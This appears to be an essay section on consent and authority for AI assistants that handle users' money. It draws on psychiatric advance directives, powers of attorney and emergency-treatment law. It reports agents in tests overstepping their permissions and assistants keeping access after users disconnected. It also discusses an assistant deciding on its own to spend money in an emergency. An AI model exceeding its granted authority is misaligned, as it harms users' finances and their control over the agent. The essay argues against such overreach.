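People who expect a crisis can decide some things before it comes. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person records while well how they want to be treated when they are ill. A self-binding directive also commits them to that treatment even if they later refuse it. It is sometimes called a "Ulysses contract", after Ulysses, who had his crew keep him tied to the mast even if he begged for release, so that he could listen to the Sirens safely. Someone with bipolar disorder might agree in advance to hospital treatment that they expect to refuse when manic. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient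 and a member of the treatment team both sign the directive, and that the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances it covers. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed patients and professionals in the Netherlands, where the law has provided for such directives since 2008.

Advance planning seems to help in psychiatry. *Advance statements in mental healthcare* cites a meta-analysis in which crisis planning reduced compulsory hospital admissions by 25% compared with usual care. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* reports a 23% reduction from another meta-analysis. It also reports significantly fewer compulsory admissions in a French randomised trial in which peer workers helped patients write their directives (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated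 by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*). Nomura and Kanou (2026), in *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem*, argue that results depend on such help and on how services handle exceptions, so a box that users tick when they install an app may achieve much less. The meta-analyses and the trial counted hospital admissions, so they don't show whether advance rules improve decisions about money.

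Many patients like the idea of binding themselves. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports that 82% of the 565 people with the disorder whose reasons it analysed endorsed these directives, mostly on the grounds that illness distorted their thinking. Support among patients generally may be lower, because only about 6% of the people the survey reached completed it, and its question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea.

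However, a person may later disagree with their earlier decision, and may be right. Of the 65 people who rejected self-binding directives, 40% said their thinking when unwell was valid. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that these contracts usually apply despite the patient's resistance, when the patient is probably legally competent. Supporters can reply that someone who has been manic four times knows how mania changes their judgement. That reply is weaker for a first bereavement, because the person has no similar experience to draw on and the loss may change what they care about for good reasons.

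Advance rules for an agent can avoid most of this conflict if they restrict only the agent. For example, a user might set the rule "Don't ask me for new powers between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m." If they then wanted to grant a new power at 2 a.m., their earlier rule would delay it by six hours, but they could still give one-off approvals in the meantime.

A rule that preserves authority is harder to justify. The man with recurrent depression might tell his agent, while well, to keep paying his rent even when he writes that nothing matters. The agent can follow that rule, because a hopeless message isn't an instruction to stop. If he clearly tells it to stop, it should remind him that the rent is due and then stop. He could protect the rent more securely with a bank standing order that the agent doesn't control.

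### Easy withdrawal

Patients can usually withdraw consent to treatment at any time, and donors can revoke a lasting power of attorney while they have capacity. Users should be able to withdraw an agent's authority in one step, which should also stop actions already in the queue. They should then see what has stopped and what they may need to do themselves, such as pay a mortgage instalment due on Friday.

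Most of the evidence on withdrawing authority describes failures. Vogel recounts that a tester of the AI assistant Instinct received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account. Michael and Roesner found that new sessions in Claude Cowork started without the old permissions, but reopening an earlier session restored them. A user who closes a window could reasonably but wrongly believe they had ended the agent's access. Vogel recommends independent tests of whether assistants fully disconnect.

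If authority is easy to withdraw, a user may withdraw it by accident and miss a payment. Showing the user a list of upcoming payments would reduce that risk without forcing them to argue with the assistant.

### When waiting would cause serious harm

Doctors can treat some patients without consent. In *Re F* (1990), Lord Goff explained that English law allows someone to act out of necessity when it isn't practicable to communicate with the person who needs help. The action must also be one that a reasonable person would take in the best interests of the person being helped.

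Two Canadian cases show how narrow this exception is. In *Marshall v Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle and removed it because he thought leaving it would endanger the patient. The court held that he acted lawfully. In *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), a doctor performing a caesarean found growths that could make another pregnancy dangerous, and tied the patient's fallopian tubes while she was unconscious. The court held him liable because she could have made that decision after she woke up. A known refusal also limits the exception. In *Malette v Shulman* (1990), an Ontario court awarded damages to a Jehovah's Witness whose doctor gave her blood while she was unconscious, despite the card she carried refusing it.

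The widowed user is awake, so the assistant can ask about the electricity bill. A late fee also isn't serious harm. If the electricity ran a home oxygen machine and the supplier was about to cut it off, the danger would be serious, but calling the supplier or the emergency services would help more than controlling the user's savings.

A harder case is a user who is unconscious in hospital when their home insurance is about to lapse, and whose assistant is able to pay the $90 renewal but has no permission to. Nearly everyone would want it paid, and French law lets people recover their expenses when they usefully manage someone else's affairs without that person's knowledge or opposition. But the assistant would be the one deciding that there was an emergency, and agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests often overstepped under ordinary pressures. Doctors who use the emergency exception, by contrast,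 have professional training and can lose their licence for abusing it.

The company can avoid most of this problem by asking on an ordinary day. A user could agree that if nobody can reach them, the assistant may spend up to $200 to stop their home insurance lapsing, and the assistant would then be acting with consent. Without such a rule, it should try to reach the user and anyone they have named for emergencies, but not spend the money. A policy will sometimes lapse as a result, though the company can reduce that risk by offering the rule to everyone. Accepting it seems better than letting every agent expand its own powers when it judges the need serious enough.

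Even a valid emergency rule covers only actions that can't wait. Paying an insurance renewal, for example, wouldn't entitle the assistant to change insurers. The assistant should also tell the user what it did as soon as it can.

### Repairing a defective grant

Some companies will discover that they have already obtained authority through a flawed process. They should first suspend that authority, without waiting for proof of what went wrong. The Office of the Public Guardian took an average of 198 working days to complete investigations into powers of attorney in 2025–26, against a target of 70, and an AI agent could make hundreds of payments in that time. During the suspension, the user can still approve individual bills.

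The company should then review everything the assistant did under the grant, starting from the first day, because problems with agents can stay hidden for a long time. Vogel cites a security firm's record of 59 incidents, which took a median of 70 days to discover. Security controls detected only 11 of them.

What the company can reverse depends on the action:

| What the assistant did | What the company should do |
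|---|---|
| Moved money between the user's accounts | Move it back if the user wants, and refund any charges |
| Paid a genuine electricity bill | Usually leave the payment alone, since the user owed the money |
| Agreed to repay a debt that was only Sam's | Tell the creditor at once that the user disputes the agreement, pay for legal advice and cover any loss that remains |
| Read years of bank statements | Delete its copies and notes, and tell the user whom it shared them with |

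Telling the creditor matters because a creditor who still believes the assistant has authority may be able to rely on its next letter too. The user shouldn't have to pay for any of this if a flawed request caused the problem. Vogel argues that companies should decide before launch who investigates unauthorised actions and how users recover their losses.

One serious case shows how problems with powers of attorney can be repaired. A local authority suspected that a donor's attorneys were neglecting the donor and giving away the donor's money. The attorneys failed to provide accounts, and the Office of the Public Guardian obtained records from financial institutions showing that the donor was in debt. The court revoked both powers, and a professional deputy took over the donor's affairs. An AI company has no such outside body to catch its mistakes, so it would have to look for them itself.

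A flaw in the wording can affect many users at once. If 5,000 people accepted a request that stated a false deadline, the company can't find out which of them relied on the deadline. It should suspend all 5,000 grants and ask again with an accurate screen. It should ask users to ratify the old authority only after the suspension and review. People who don't answer should keep the narrower permissions they had before.

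### The widowed user's request, redesigned

At 2 a.m., the assistant asks only to pay the electricity company $180 from savings. The permission covers only that payee and amount, and expires at 5 p.m., when the late fee would apply. The user can approve it right away or in the morning. The assistant doesn't bring up standing authority. If the user does, the app records what they want and explains that everyone waits two days before a large permission takes effect.

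In Variant A, the user sees the neutral screen two days later, at 10 a.m. It offers only the power to pay household bills, with the illustrative limits of $200 a bill and $600 a month for three months. The user can go through it with a sister or friend. If the user confirms, the assistant starts paying bills and sends a list of payments each month. It drafts letters to creditors but shows each one to the user before sending it. Power over savings is a separate request, which the user can ignore.

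In Variant B, the two-day wait does little, so the separate screen matters more. There the user reads that the assistant won't learn of a refusal, and the assistant declines to advise on the request. The user can still grant the small bill-paying permission, since the possible loss is limited to $1,800. Before the assistant gets continuing power over savings or debts, the user would talk privately to someone independent, such as a debt adviser from a charity. The nightly conversations continue whatever the user decides.

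**Variant C.** The assistant has read the email in which the son threatens to take the car, so the company can't rely on the user's tap as consent. The universal delay helps because the user can truthfully tell the son that the app makes everyone wait, but the son can keep up the pressure until it ends. The company should use those two days to contact the user through a channel the user has marked as private, and offer a conversation with an independent person while the son is out. If no private channel exists, it should avoid sending anything the son might see. A second yes given with the son in the room would be no more reliable than the first. The $180 payment can go ahead if the user wants it, but the company should activate the wider authority only once it has good reason to think the threat has gone.

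### Whether this abandons people who need help

A critic could say that these safeguards fail the people they are meant to protect. The widowed user asked for relief and got one paid bill, a two-day wait and another screen. Someone with more energy would get through the same steps easily.

On the first night, though, the user loses little. The assistant still pays the urgent bill, reads the post that arrives by email and drafts replies. The user has to approve things one at a time for two more days. That is a burden three weeks after a death, and some people will miss a creditor's deadline because of it. But a mistaken agreement to pay Sam's debts could burden the user for years.

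The complaint is stronger for the man with recurrent depression. A three-month limit could expire during an episode, when he can't face renewing it. He should be able to choose a longer period while well, perhaps a year, with the same spending caps and a reminder sent to both him and someone he chooses. A rigid limit would push him back towards having his brother manage his money.

People with nobody to consult need another option. England lets donors use a professional certifier if no friend is suitable, but a fee would exclude some of them. A company that requires an independent conversation for its largest grants of authority should pay for that conversation and let an outside charity choose the adviser. If it won't, it should keep offering smaller permissions that don't require the conversation.

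The critic would be right about a company that adopted the delays but not the one-off payment, because it could claim to be cautious while the user's electricity bill went unpaid.
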